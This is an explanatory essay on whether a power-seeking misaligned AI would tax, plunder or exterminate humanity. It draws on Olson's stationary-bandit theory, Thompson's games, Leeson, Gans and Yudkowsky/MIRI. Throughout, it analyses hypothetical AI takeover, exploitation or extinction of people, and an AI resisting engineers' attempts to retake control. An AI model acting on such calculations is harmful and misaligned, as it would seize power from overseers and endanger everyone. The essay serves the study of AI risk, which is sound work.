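# Would a power-seeking AI preserve and exploit human society rather than destroy it?

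## The question, and the theory of why rulers tax instead of plunder

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often reason in two steps. In the first, an AI with the wrong goals becomes strong enough to overrule every government, army and company. In the second, it kills everyone, either because people are in its way or because it has another use for the resources they need to survive. The second step needs its own argument, because human rulers have often had the power to rob or kill everyone under them, and for most of recorded history they mostly collected taxes instead.

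Suppose an AI can do as it likes with the eight billion people alive today and cares nothing for them. It could let them keep working and take part of what they produce each year. It could seize everything within reach at once and leave them to fend for themselves. Or it could kill them and use their land, energy and materials for something else. Which option would benefit it most? Economists and political scientists have a theory of how human rulers make this kind of choice. Much of it comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, who also identified conditions under which it fails.

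### Misalignment, takeover and extinction

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its goals makes it cut one off during certain storms. This may hurt people, but it does not endanger humanity as a whole. The system becomes power-seeking if it starts to gain and keep resources and control because they help it reach its goals. For instance, it might break into other computers to plan its electricity deliveries better, or resist engineers who try to take the grid away from it. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world's main resources and decisions against human wishes, whether or not humans survive.

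Misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned. Economic models of takeover tend to assume the other extreme. For example, Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies Olson's theory to a superintelligent AI that gives human welfare zero weight.

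Philosophers disagree about whether AI agents will seek power. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not show that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that they will seek power, but thinks it may predict little except about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Asking what an AI would do with humanity takes for granted that it sought power and got it.

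Humanity could lose control of such an AI without being killed by it. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They list human extinction among the most severe outcomes that some experts consider plausible, and they report wide disagreement about how likely any of this is. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the same definition, adds that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, since humanity might survive in a dystopia or on the margins of a world it no longer runs. Carlsmith's argument also deliberately allows for survival. One premise is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and another is that this would be an existential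 catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but neither premise requires anyone to die.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss that people could suffer. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans and can make them do what they would not otherwise do. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build a decent day-to-day life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that matter to them. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole no longer has a say in where civilisation goes. Bales does not include extinction in the list. Extinction would plausibly disenfranchise humanity, but humanity can also be disenfranchised and survive for a very long time.

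People taxed by an AI would be dominated by it, and they would probably have lost their say over the future as well. How badly they lived from day to day would depend on how much the AI took. Bales expects worse if its goals are large and open-ended, since it would want as much work out of people as it could get. He gives two reasons why an AI might want power over humans: to use their labour, and to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Only the first gives it a reason to keep them alive, because killing them would achieve the second just as well. An AI might also buy labour instead of forcing it, and Bales thinks this quite possible as long as humans could fight back, perhaps with other AI systems on their side. The case is harder if nobody can fight back, because the AI is then in the position of Olson's autocrat.

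### From roving bandit to ruler

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) starts with a country without a government, where armed bands wander and rob whomever they meet. He calls the leader of such a band a roving bandit. A roving bandit has no reason to hold back, because the next band will take whatever he leaves. Farmers who expect to lose their harvest plant and store little, so soon little is left to steal and the bandits are poor too.

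Olson found the solution while reading about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. They had conquered territories with armed followings, appointed themselves lords, taxed the population heavily and kept much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against bandits, and he defeated the fairly large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson, because bandits rob a village and leave, while a warlord stays and robs it every year.

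People produce more when they expect to keep more of what they produce. A bandit who settles down, whom Olson calls a stationary bandit, can take a regular share and leave them the rest. They can keep the rest only if nobody else steals it, so he has to drive off or kill every other thief in his territory. Once he has a monopoly on theft, farmers grow more because they keep part of any increase. They also save and invest out of what remains after tax, and a fixed share of the larger harvest brings the bandit more than he ever got from raiding. In Olson's account, the bandit then becomes a hereditary ruler.

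The tax gives the ruler a stake in his subjects' total output, which Olson calls an encompassing interest. He loses revenue when they produce less, so he has a reason to maintain what makes them productive, such as order, roads and a sound currency. He also has a reason to forbid anyone to murder or maim them, because each of them pays tax. This step matters most for AI because it gives a ruler who places no value on human life a reason to protect it, even without conscience, religion or law.

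Olson dislikes the phrase "predatory state" for this reason. A wolf preys on elk and does nothing for them, whereas the settled ruler is more like a rancher, who makes sure his cattle have water and protection. The comparison is less comforting than Olson seems to intend, because ranchers send cattle to slaughter and sell the herd if they would earn more by growing wheat on the land.

Olson's evidence is little more than the one warlord and a very long stretch of history. He notes that from the empire of Sargon of Akkad to the reign of Louis XVI, most people lived under autocrats who taxed them, and civilisation still advanced, with only occasional interruptions by roving bandits. This record makes taxation look like the normal choice of rulers who can take what they want. But all of these rulers depended on human work for their food, palaces and armies, so a theory based on them may rely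 on that dependence.

### How much the ruler takes, and what he gives back

A ruler of this kind still wants as much as he can get. Olson observes that autocrats' personal luxuries, such as Versailles or the Taj Mahal, cost their societies less than their desire for armies, prestige and territory, and that this desire has no natural limit. The ruler holds back because heavier taxes shrink the economy he taxes.

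Suppose, for example, that people produce 100 units a year if nobody taxes them, and that a tax at rate *t* reduces output linearly, to 100 × (1 − *t*). The ruler's revenue is the tax rate times output, or 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left to the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
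| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue peaks at 25, when the tax rate is one half. If the ruler raised the rate by one more percentage point, he would collect an extra 0.5 on the existing output of 50. But output would fall by 1, and he would lose his half of that, which cancels the gain. Beyond this point he loses more than he gains. At the peak, his subjects produce half of what they would if he kept order without taxing them, and they hand over half of what they produce. Olson argues that they are still better off than under anarchy, where roving bandits leave people little to live on and little reason to produce. He believes that real autocrats have pushed taxes all the way to this peak. In his account, the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all the revenue they could, and the Roman Empire eventually pushed its rates to the peak or past it.

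The same share determines how much the ruler spends on public goods, such as order, roads and flood defences, which raise everyone's output. If a ruler who receives one third of all income spends one unit on a road and national income rises by three, he gets exactly one unit back. So he spends on public goods until the last unit spent raises income by three. Suppose four projects are open to him, each costing 1. Suppressing bandits would raise income by 10, a road by 5, a canal by 2.5 and a bridge by 1.5. All four would raise national income by more than they cost. But the ruler's third of the gains would be about 3.3, 1.7, 0.8 and 0.5, so he suppresses the bandits and builds the road, but doesn't build the canal or the bridge.

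McGuire and Olson (1996) turned this reasoning into a formal model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, and Azfar and McGuire (2001) restate it in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*. If *Y* is total output, which falls with the tax rate *t* and rises with spending on public goods *G*, the autocrat maximises *tY* − *G*. He raises the tax rate until revenue stops growing, and he spends on public goods until the last unit raises output by 1/*t*, which is the rule of three again when *t* is one third. Azfar and McGuire summarise the proof as showing that even the most rapacious dictator invests in his economy, provided that his government will endure.

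McGuire and Olson also proved that a democratic majority that sets the taxes always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. Both collect tax revenue, but the majority's members also work and trade, so a fall in output reduces their own earnings as well as their revenue. In the example above, a ruling group that earns a quarter of all market income does best with a tax rate of one third, which gives it 33.3 in taxes and after-tax earnings, compared with 31.25 at a rate of one half. A group that earns half of all income or more does best by taking nothing from the others. McGuire and Olson call such a group a super-encompassing interest, and they proved that it also supplies the ideal amount of public goods. A misaligned AI whose only stake in human work was its tax revenue would be at the opposite extreme, in the same position as the autocrat.

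Azfar and McGuire add that a local council under such a ruler gains nothing for its voters by levying its own tax. Suppose the ruler lets a province elect a council that may tax and spend the revenue on local public goods. He already taxes at his preferred rate of one half, and the council adds one percentage point. The higher rate lowers output by 1 and brings the council about 0.5. The ruler has already funded public goods up to the point where one more unit of spending would raise output by two, so the council's 0.5 raises output by 1. Output returns to its original level, but the people now pay 51% of it instead of 50%. A council that wants the best for its voters will therefore levy no tax. If the model carried over, an AI could disenfranchise people in a sense without banning anything, because every human parliament could remain but none could do anything useful with a budget.

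### Two conditions

Olson argues that the simplest hunting and gathering peoples had little or no reason to subjugate another tribe or keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough above subsistence to justify guarding him. He cites a survey of ethnographic accounts in which slaves hardly appear among the simplest peoples but are rather common among more advanced agricultural ones. Farming made captives more valuable, so slavery and kingship became profitable.

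Upkeep is everything needed to keep a person alive, working and under control: food, land, energy and guards. Surplus is what the person produces beyond upkeep, and is the most a ruler can take year after year. In the tax example, the subjects had 25 left at the ruler's preferred rate. If they need 36 in food and fuel to stay alive and fit for work, he has to stop at a rate of 40%, where they produce 60 and he gets 24. If they need 64, he has to stop at 20% and gets 16. If guarding them also takes 16, he is left with nothing and has no encompassing interest, however firmly he holds the territory.

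The theory does not predict what he does with the people then. He may ignore them, drive them away or kill them. Bales sees the same difficulty with AI. A system too weak to rule humans cannot exploit them, while one that does every job better than they do has little to gain from their labour. Exploitation needs an AI of intermediate capability, in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", or one that is strong in the abilities that win power and weak in some others. He leaves open whether there is such a zone. Any AI able to subdue humanity may already be too capable to need it.

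Olson's other condition is that the ruler expects to stay in power. In the tax example, the subjects have produced 50 by harvest time and expect to hand over half. If the ruler took all 50, he would gain 25 this year but lose revenue in later years, when people would no longer trust him enough to plant. Taking everything therefore makes sense only if he doesn't expect to rule for many more years. Olson argues that an autocrat who cares only about getting through the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year, which includes nearly every mill, ship and herd in the country. He also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money. With no reason to consider future output, he has the incentives of a roving bandit and, Olson writes, becomes one.

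An autocrat may plan for the short term even if he expects to live long. Olson notes that in wartime he may be sure of ruling somewhere but quite unsure which provinces he will still hold, which gives him reason to plunder those he might lose. For the same reason, an AI with rivals could behave worse than one without them.

The bandit's victims must also believe that he will limit what he takes before they will produce for him. McGuire and Olson (1998), in the abstract to a reprint of their article, describe him as making it clear that he will take only a given percentage. Olson doubts that his victims can ever fully believe this, since no court or parliament can hold an absolute ruler to his word. He also concedes that his picture of autocracy is somewhat too rosy because it assumes that the ruler has an indefinitely long future and that his subjects know it.

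The formal models do not show whether a ruler would tax rather than plunder, because they assume conditions under which he would tax. *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire, 2015), which extends the 1996 model, explicitly assumes that the king holds power indefinitely and spends nothing to hold it. It also leaves aside how far ahead the government looks and what it costs to collect taxes and enforce its rule. The results therefore describe how a ruler taxes once he is secure, patient and free of the cost of guarding his power.

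### Tax, plunder or extermination

For an AI that has taken over, taxing means keeping people alive and productive and taking part of what they make. The AI gets a stream of goods and services for as long as the arrangement lasts, and can still use any human abilities it lacks. It has to leave people enough to live on and some reason to work, spend resources on policing and guards, and accept the risk that they will one day rebel. People also occupy land and use energy that the AI might want.

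Plunder means taking everything within reach at once. The AI immediately gets existing stocks of metal, fuel, machines and computers, without having to earn anyone's trust. But it gives up most of what people would have produced later, because survivors who have lost their tools and seed produce little, and even less if they expect to be plundered again. The AI need not kill anyone on purpose, but many people would die as a result of the plunder.

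An AI that exterminated humans would lose all their future output and every skill that exists only in human heads. Killing them would also take effort, and would be risky if it failed halfway. In return, the AI would no longer have to support humans or face any threat from them, and it could freely use everything they had occupied.

Olson's argument is about the choice between taxing and plundering. Killing matters in it only because it loses taxpayers. That was usually true for the rulers he described, because farmland without farmers yields no grain. An AI that relied on people to run its mines and power stations would be in much the same position. But if machines could do the work, the AI would get something from the land even with the people gone, and it would gain from keeping them alive only if taxing them brought in more.

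## The view that a superintelligence would rule and tax humans

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, thinks that an AI in the position of Olson's autocrat would behave much like that autocrat. His paper, published in November 2025, is about a superintelligence, an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. In his example, the AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc that people own.

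Whatever its goal, the AI will get further if it gives up as little as possible for its zinc, so whether it robs people depends on how much it would lose by robbing them. Thompson works this out in four games, simple models in which each player picks the move that is best for itself, given how the other will respond. In each game after the first, he removes something that protected people in the previous one.

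### Punishment and flight

In the first game, human governments can still punish the AI. The AI moves first, and either buys zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, people can accept the loss, or they can use resources to take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine, a cap on the AI's electricity or the loss of its internet access. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, and worst if it steals and is punished, so its choice depends on whether people would punish it. Suppose an unpunished theft would leave people 10 units worse off. If punishing the AI would leave them only 6 units worse off, they will punish it, and the AI, which can foresee this, buys its zinc. If punishing it would leave them 15 units worse off, they will accept the loss, and the AI steals.

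Thompson accepts that some theft would go unpunished, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. But he doesn't let the AI choose how much to steal. If it could choose, it could take 5 at a time, always less than the cost of punishing it, and over the years it might take far more than it could in one large theft. People could deter this by punishing small thefts at a loss, if they could convince the AI that they would keep doing it.

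In the second game, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but other AIs are equally strong, and each has a monopoly on theft in its own area. The game now repeats forever. The AI can now skim, which means taking only part of the zinc, and people can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory. Thompson assumes that if the AI ever steals everything, people leave for good. The AI must therefore choose between one large haul followed by small ones and a moderate haul every period. If it cares enough about the future, it skims and people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for human subjects by taking less from them.

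People gain from being able to leave only if they have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, but he doesn't show that competition would make it take less. In his account, the AI also can't close its borders, although it can take everything people own. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, points out that weak people can discipline a strong trader by refusing to deal with him if they can move and he can't, but that if he can move and they can't, he comes and takes what he wants. People can't move their mines and farms, while an AI could run on computers on several continents.

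Rivalry could also lead an AI to treat people worse, as Olson's autocrat does in wartime. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the AIs compete. Each AI has a reason to treat people well if they can leave, but if the AIs fight over territory, each has a reason to take what it can from any land it might lose.

### One ruler and no way out

Thompson's third game covers the case where people have nowhere to flee, because the AIs collude or one of them is much stronger than the rest. This is Olson's autocracy with an AI as the autocrat. The humans have no moves, while the AI can trade, steal everything or tax. It never trades, because it can get zinc through taxes without giving anything in return.

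The AI gets *S* from stealing everything once, *T* each period from taxing, and *s* each period after a theft, when people produce less. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s*. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. A more patient AI has a δ closer to 1.

Taxing forever is worth *T* now, δ*T* for the next period, δ²*T* for the one after, and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). So the AI does at least as well by taxing if

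*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose that stealing everything brings in 100, taxing brings in 40 a period, and people who have lost everything yield 10 a period. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if δ is at least two thirds. Stealing brings in 60 more than taxing today but 30 less in every later period.

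| Discount factor δ | Value of taxing forever | Value of stealing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | Steal |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | Tax |

If a period is a year, two thirds is a low threshold. An AI just below it would turn down an investment that returned 50% a year, which few human investors would do. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than that, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns that developers who make an AI short-sighted in the hope that it will not seek power could end up with a plunderer.

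The AI might even help people produce more. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, compares this to domestication, with an AI partly "farming" humans for the benefits they could provide. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient slave-owner would give people food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them over the long run, and would not torture them if torture made them less productive. He thinks this incentive would protect people from gratuitous cruelty. It wouldn't protect them from cruelty that benefited the owner, however, or give the owner a reason to care for people too old or ill to work.

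Olson doubted that an absolute ruler's subjects could fully believe his promises. Thompson suggests that the AI might limit itself, for instance with a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share, or a set procedure it must follow before taking anything. People who trusted these limits would produce more, so the AI could end up with more even after giving up the option of taking everything. But nobody in this game can enforce the limits, so the most the AI could offer is a long record of keeping to them.

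### Payment in advance

In the last game, the AI meets people only once, so it has no stake in the future. This might happen if many AIs had weak control over the same zinc and none could count on coming back for more. Under Olson's theory, the AI would plunder. Thompson's answer draws on Leeson's study of trade in west central Africa.

In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans travelled inland from the Angolan coast to buy ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villages around the upper Zambezi and the Kasai. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 members and usually had more guns than the villagers, who could get guns only from the traders. The villagers couldn't defeat such a caravan or chase it back to the coast, and it could steal any ivory they had ready for sale. Yet by the end of the century, Angola alone was exporting close to $4 million worth of goods a year from the remote interior.

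Leeson, drawing on the reports of about 20 European travellers, attributes this to credit. Villagers kept few goods in stock and left ivory and rubber unharvested. The traders paid first, mostly in cloth, tobacco and alcohol, and waited months or years for delivery. The villagers soon used up what they received, so a caravan could not take it back. They also had a reason to deliver, since a caravan that came back and found nothing would plunder what little they had. The traders, in turn, now needed the villagers alive and well in order to be repaid.

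In Leeson's model, a village first decides whether to produce a surplus or only enough to live on. If it produces a surplus, the caravan comes and takes it. Without credit, the village therefore produces only for itself and the caravan stays at home, which leaves both worse off than if they had traded. With credit, the caravan pays in advance for goods to be delivered later, provided it is patient enough to prefer the later profit to what it would earn by staying at home.

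Thompson puts a superintelligence in the caravan's place. If people produce plenty of zinc, the AI takes it all. If they produce only for themselves, it can steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they will deliver later. He assumes that stealing so little is worth less than using the same energy and computing power elsewhere, so the AI either pays or ignores them. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to the AI on delivery, net of what it pays, and ignoring people is worth 30. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor is at least 30/50, or 0.6. Otherwise, it ignores them and they live at subsistence. In both cases the AI does not plunder them, although it could overpower them at any time and has no long-term interest in them.

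### The three failures

Thompson argues that the AI will not take everything if people can punish it or escape from it effectively enough, or if it is patient enough. He concludes that the worst outcome for humanity requires all three protections to fail.

His second game does not quite support this. In that game, an impatient AI with rivals steals everything in the first period, even though people can leave. Leaving protects them from further thefts by the same AI, but not from the first. So the claim holds if the worst outcome means being robbed in every period forever, but if losing everything once is bad enough to count, weak enforcement and an impatient AI are enough to cause it.

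The paper seems to have drawn no published reply so far. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had promised to share serious models of AI doom on his blog, Marginal Revolution, posted it there in November 2025 under the title *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*. He wrote that readers might or might not agree, and that the point was to build a literature rather than treat any single paper as the final word. Another economist, James D. Miller, shares some of Thompson's hope but is much less confident. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, he says humanity's best chance is that even unaligned superintelligences might find it useful to preserve humanity. He puts the odds of survival at 10 to 40%.

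### Where the payoffs come from

Thompson's condition for taxing depends on the order of *S*, *T* and *s* by size, which he assumes. A discount factor below 1 can satisfy the condition only if *T* is larger than *s*, and in that case a patient enough AI will tax. So the conclusion that a patient AI taxes follows almost directly from the assumption that people who keep part of their output yield more each period than people who have lost everything.

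That is plausible for farmers deciding how much to plant. But McGuire and Olson derived the ruler's revenue from how output responds to taxes, whereas Thompson assumes it. He also doesn't separately count the cost of ruling people. Suppose the 40 in the example is gross revenue and the AI has to spend 30 of it on police and tax collection, leaving 10 a period. If it could still collect 10 a period, without those costs, from people it had already robbed, even the most patient AI would do better to steal first.

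The order of the AI's payoffs also changes between games. In the game with a single ruler, buying zinc is worth less to the AI than stealing from people it has already robbed. In the last game, buying is worth more than stealing from people who produce only for themselves, because they have almost nothing to steal. The subjects of a single ruler could also produce less, but Thompson doesn't give them that option. Adding it would help his case, because if they could reduce what the AI gets after a theft from 10 to 0, the AI would tax at any discount factor of at least 0.6 instead of two thirds.

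A larger gap is that nobody dies in any of the four games. In the worst outcome under a single ruler, the AI robs people in every period, which requires them to stay alive and keep producing. Thompson sets out to answer the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity, but his AI can't choose to kill people and use their land for something else, so his results are only about how harshly it would exploit them.

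Leaving out extermination matters little if the AI needs human workers. Thompson argues that even an AI better than humans at making zinc would still want their output, because its computing power would have more valuable uses, such as interstellar engineering. This is an argument from comparative advantage, and the whole tax base depends on it. If machines could produce more than 40 a period from the same land and energy, taxing humans would no longer be the AI's best choice, however patient it was.

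### Could people withhold their work?

Paying in advance makes sense for the AI only if people would otherwise produce very little. People would not have to organise to hold back production. In Leeson's model, a village that produces a surplus loses it to the next caravan, so producing only for subsistence is its best choice whatever the other villages do. This differs from a general strike, which would be nearly impossible to organise among eight billion people because each worker can gain by going back to work while the others stay out.

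If stealing from a valley takes a fixed amount of effort, such as sending machines there, one family could safely grow a little more than it needs because the extra would not be worth the trip. Each family therefore has a small incentive to overproduce, but if they all did, the combined surplus would be enough to justify the trip and could attract the theft they were all trying to avoid.

The other difficulty is the price people would get for their output. They can hold back output without coordinating, but they would have to coordinate to bargain for a good share of the gains from trade. Leeson notes that a caravan without competitors could pay villagers barely more than they would get by producing for themselves. Some villagers did much better. One traveller complained that people who dealt regularly with the coast had so much cloth that they refused to sell or asked more than he could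 afford. Billions of separate sellers facing a single AI would be in a far weaker position. In Thompson's model, people get their highest possible payoff from trade, but he doesn't model the bargaining over price that would determine its size.

In Leeson's account, a caravan could also steal goods, such as ivory, that villagers had gathered to repay another caravan. He thinks this was difficult because the thief would have needed to know exactly when the goods were ready, and because traders had reason to defend the villagers who owed them. A superintelligence would probably know when a shipment of zinc was ready. In the world Thompson suggests, where many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, this kind of theft could discourage all of them from paying in advance.

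Some kinds of wealth were also harder for villagers to hide. Those who owned livestock or slaves couldn't leave them in the forest until a buyer had paid. Leeson finds that patient caravans would still trade with such communities while impatient ones would plunder them, and that every caravan would plunder if the visible wealth was worth more than the trade. The villagers could recover only some of their losses, by charging peaceful caravans tribute before trading. Modern societies have much wealth that they can't hide, including power stations, mines, factories and data centres. Even if people stopped producing zinc tomorrow, all of this would still be there for an AI that had only one chance to take from them. Thompson's last game leaves out this existing wealth, so it covers only wealth that people have yet to produce.

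Withholding fails completely if the AI can force people to work. Leeson's evidence suggests as much. Angola banned the slave trade in 1836 and slavery in 1858, although illegal trading continued. Travellers rarely mention credit agreements in the first half of the nineteenth century but often mention them in the second, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important than slaves. Leeson's explanation is that credit offered little protection against caravans that came for slaves, because the people they wanted to seize were already there.

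An AI that wanted human labour could seize the workers, as the slavers did, instead of paying for what they might produce. Thompson treats slavery as a variant of taxation, in which the owner's self-interest limits how badly it treats people, but he doesn't consider how slavery would affect the bargaining power he gives them in the last game. It is hard to force good work from someone whose effort nobody can judge, such as a researcher or a repairman working alone, so such a person might be able to hold out for payment. But a superintelligence could judge far more kinds of work than any human overseer, so fewer people would have this protection.

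### An AI that cannot control its own agents

Thompson assumes that the AI can control any other AIs it uses to carry out its plans. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) drops this assumption and concludes that the AI might never take over.

Gans starts with a "jungle economy", in which there is no property law and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources to make paperclips, it ends up with everything. But the AI doesn't start out strong, so it first has to learn how to seize resources. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, the paperclip AI would therefore have to create an AI whose goal was to accumulate power.

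A paperclip AI that created a stronger AI with a different goal would have the same problem as the humans who created the paperclip AI. The new AI would seize its resources and leave it unable to make any paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresees this never switches the new one on. It does create AIs that do research, because they have no power to take anything from it. It gets all its resources by voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence can't make humans worse off. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues on similar grounds in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that capable, goal-seeking systems have a less straightforward reason to improve themselves than classic arguments for AI risk assume.

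Gans argues that even an assistant designed to hand over whatever it seized would have reason to keep itself running and gather more power in case the paperclip AI needed it again. This would use resources that could have gone into paperclips. Gans says his paper can't settle whether an AI could instead improve itself directly and still keep its original goal. If it could, it would not need an assistant and would go ahead with the takeover. He urges AI researchers and philosophers to work on the question.

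Gans published the paper in *AI & Society* in 2026, eight years after he first circulated it. Even if he is right about AIs that improve themselves in this way, his argument would not apply to an AI that was already strong enough to overrule humans when people switched it on. Thompson deliberately considers the harder case, where the AI can control its assistants and only its own interest in human output holds it back.

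### Bribing an AI that needs nothing

Thompson also considers an AI that doesn't want anything people have. It might be self-sufficient, able to run, repair and expand its hardware, energy supply and factories without human work. It would have little reason to rob anyone, but its factories might still poison the air or heat the planet. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. He takes the idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that a polluter and its victims can both gain from such a deal if it doesn't cost too much to negotiate and enforce. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay.

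To bribe the AI, people also need something that it wants, can't seize, and can't get more easily elsewhere. Suppose the AI would save 100 by using the dirtier process, and people would lose 1,000. If both sides were companies, the one being harmed could pay the other 500 to use the cleaner process, and both would gain. But an AI that needs nothing from people has no use for their 500, whether in money, zinc or work. If it did want something they owned, such as land, it could take it.

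Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the last condition in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, considers whether people could pay an AI to leave them some sunlight. He compares this to trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault has about $170 billion, and the cookie might even be worth more than $77 to him, but he still won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

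## The view that a superintelligence would destroy humanity

Thompson's AI can't clear people off their land and use it for something else, but Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to do roughly that. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its first mission, according to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, was to build safe advanced AI, but it now wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's website has answers to questions about whether an AI might trade with people, find them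 useful or keep them around.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made parts of this case earlier. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most goals give an AI reason to acquire resources and remove threats. He observed that people might be threats and are certainly physical resources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the broader view the extinction doctrine, but includes in it people who expect humanity to survive without power, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die.

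The argument that a superintelligence would destroy humanity has five premises. First, the AI would not value people for their own sake. Second, it would have other uses for the matter, land and energy that people depend on. Third, people could interfere with it, for example by building a rival AI. Fourth, it could kill them with little effort. Fifth, nothing else, such as law or other AIs, would stop it.

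A superintelligence might drive humanity extinct because people threaten it, because it wants the resources that keep them alive, or as a side effect of building on a huge scale. The argument can hold even if one of these reasons doesn't apply. For example, an AI with nothing to fear from people could still kill them for resources or by accident.

### Better uses for the same atoms

Yudkowsky once asked the economist Bryan Caplan, who doesn't share his fears, which of Yudkowsky's premises he rejected. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. But an AI that isn't nice could still keep people around if it has some use for them.

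The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because they are good at simplifying things. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an answer on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar argument about an AI that loves symmetry. People have symmetrical bodies and make symmetrical things, such as car wheels. But the AI could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical, and factories without people could make more wheels. Even if only humans fit its idea of symmetry, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

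They compare this to farming. People keep hens, often in terrible conditions, because they have no more efficient way to make eggs, and they have bred meat chickens with breasts so large that some can't walk. Thompson's slave-owner also looks after people only as far as the slave-owner benefits, but Thompson expects this to include healthcare and education. Which comparison fits better depends on what the AI uses people for. If it used them for research and repairs, it would need them to be healthy and skilled, whereas hens need very little care to lay eggs.

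The premise that people are useless to an AI concerns the best way it could ever find to achieve its goals. An AI that has just taken over has to start with the people and machines that already exist, much as farmers will keep hens until someone invents a cheaper way to produce eggs. The premise may therefore be true in the long run but false for years after a takeover. Even an AI that had no use for people might preserve them if it cared about them slightly for their own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that slight care would help only if it were of exactly the right kind.

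### The price of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues against some optimists' claim that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no need of Earth. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Plants on Earth would then get sunlight only if the AI left a gap in the sphere.

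The hole would deprive the AI of very little sunlight. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*², so its share of the light is (*R*/2*d*)². The radius is about 6.4 million metres and the distance about 150 billion metres, so the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, so Yudkowsky's arithmetic is right. The book's website gives the same fraction in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, but the percentage printed beside it, 0.0000045%, is 100 times too large.

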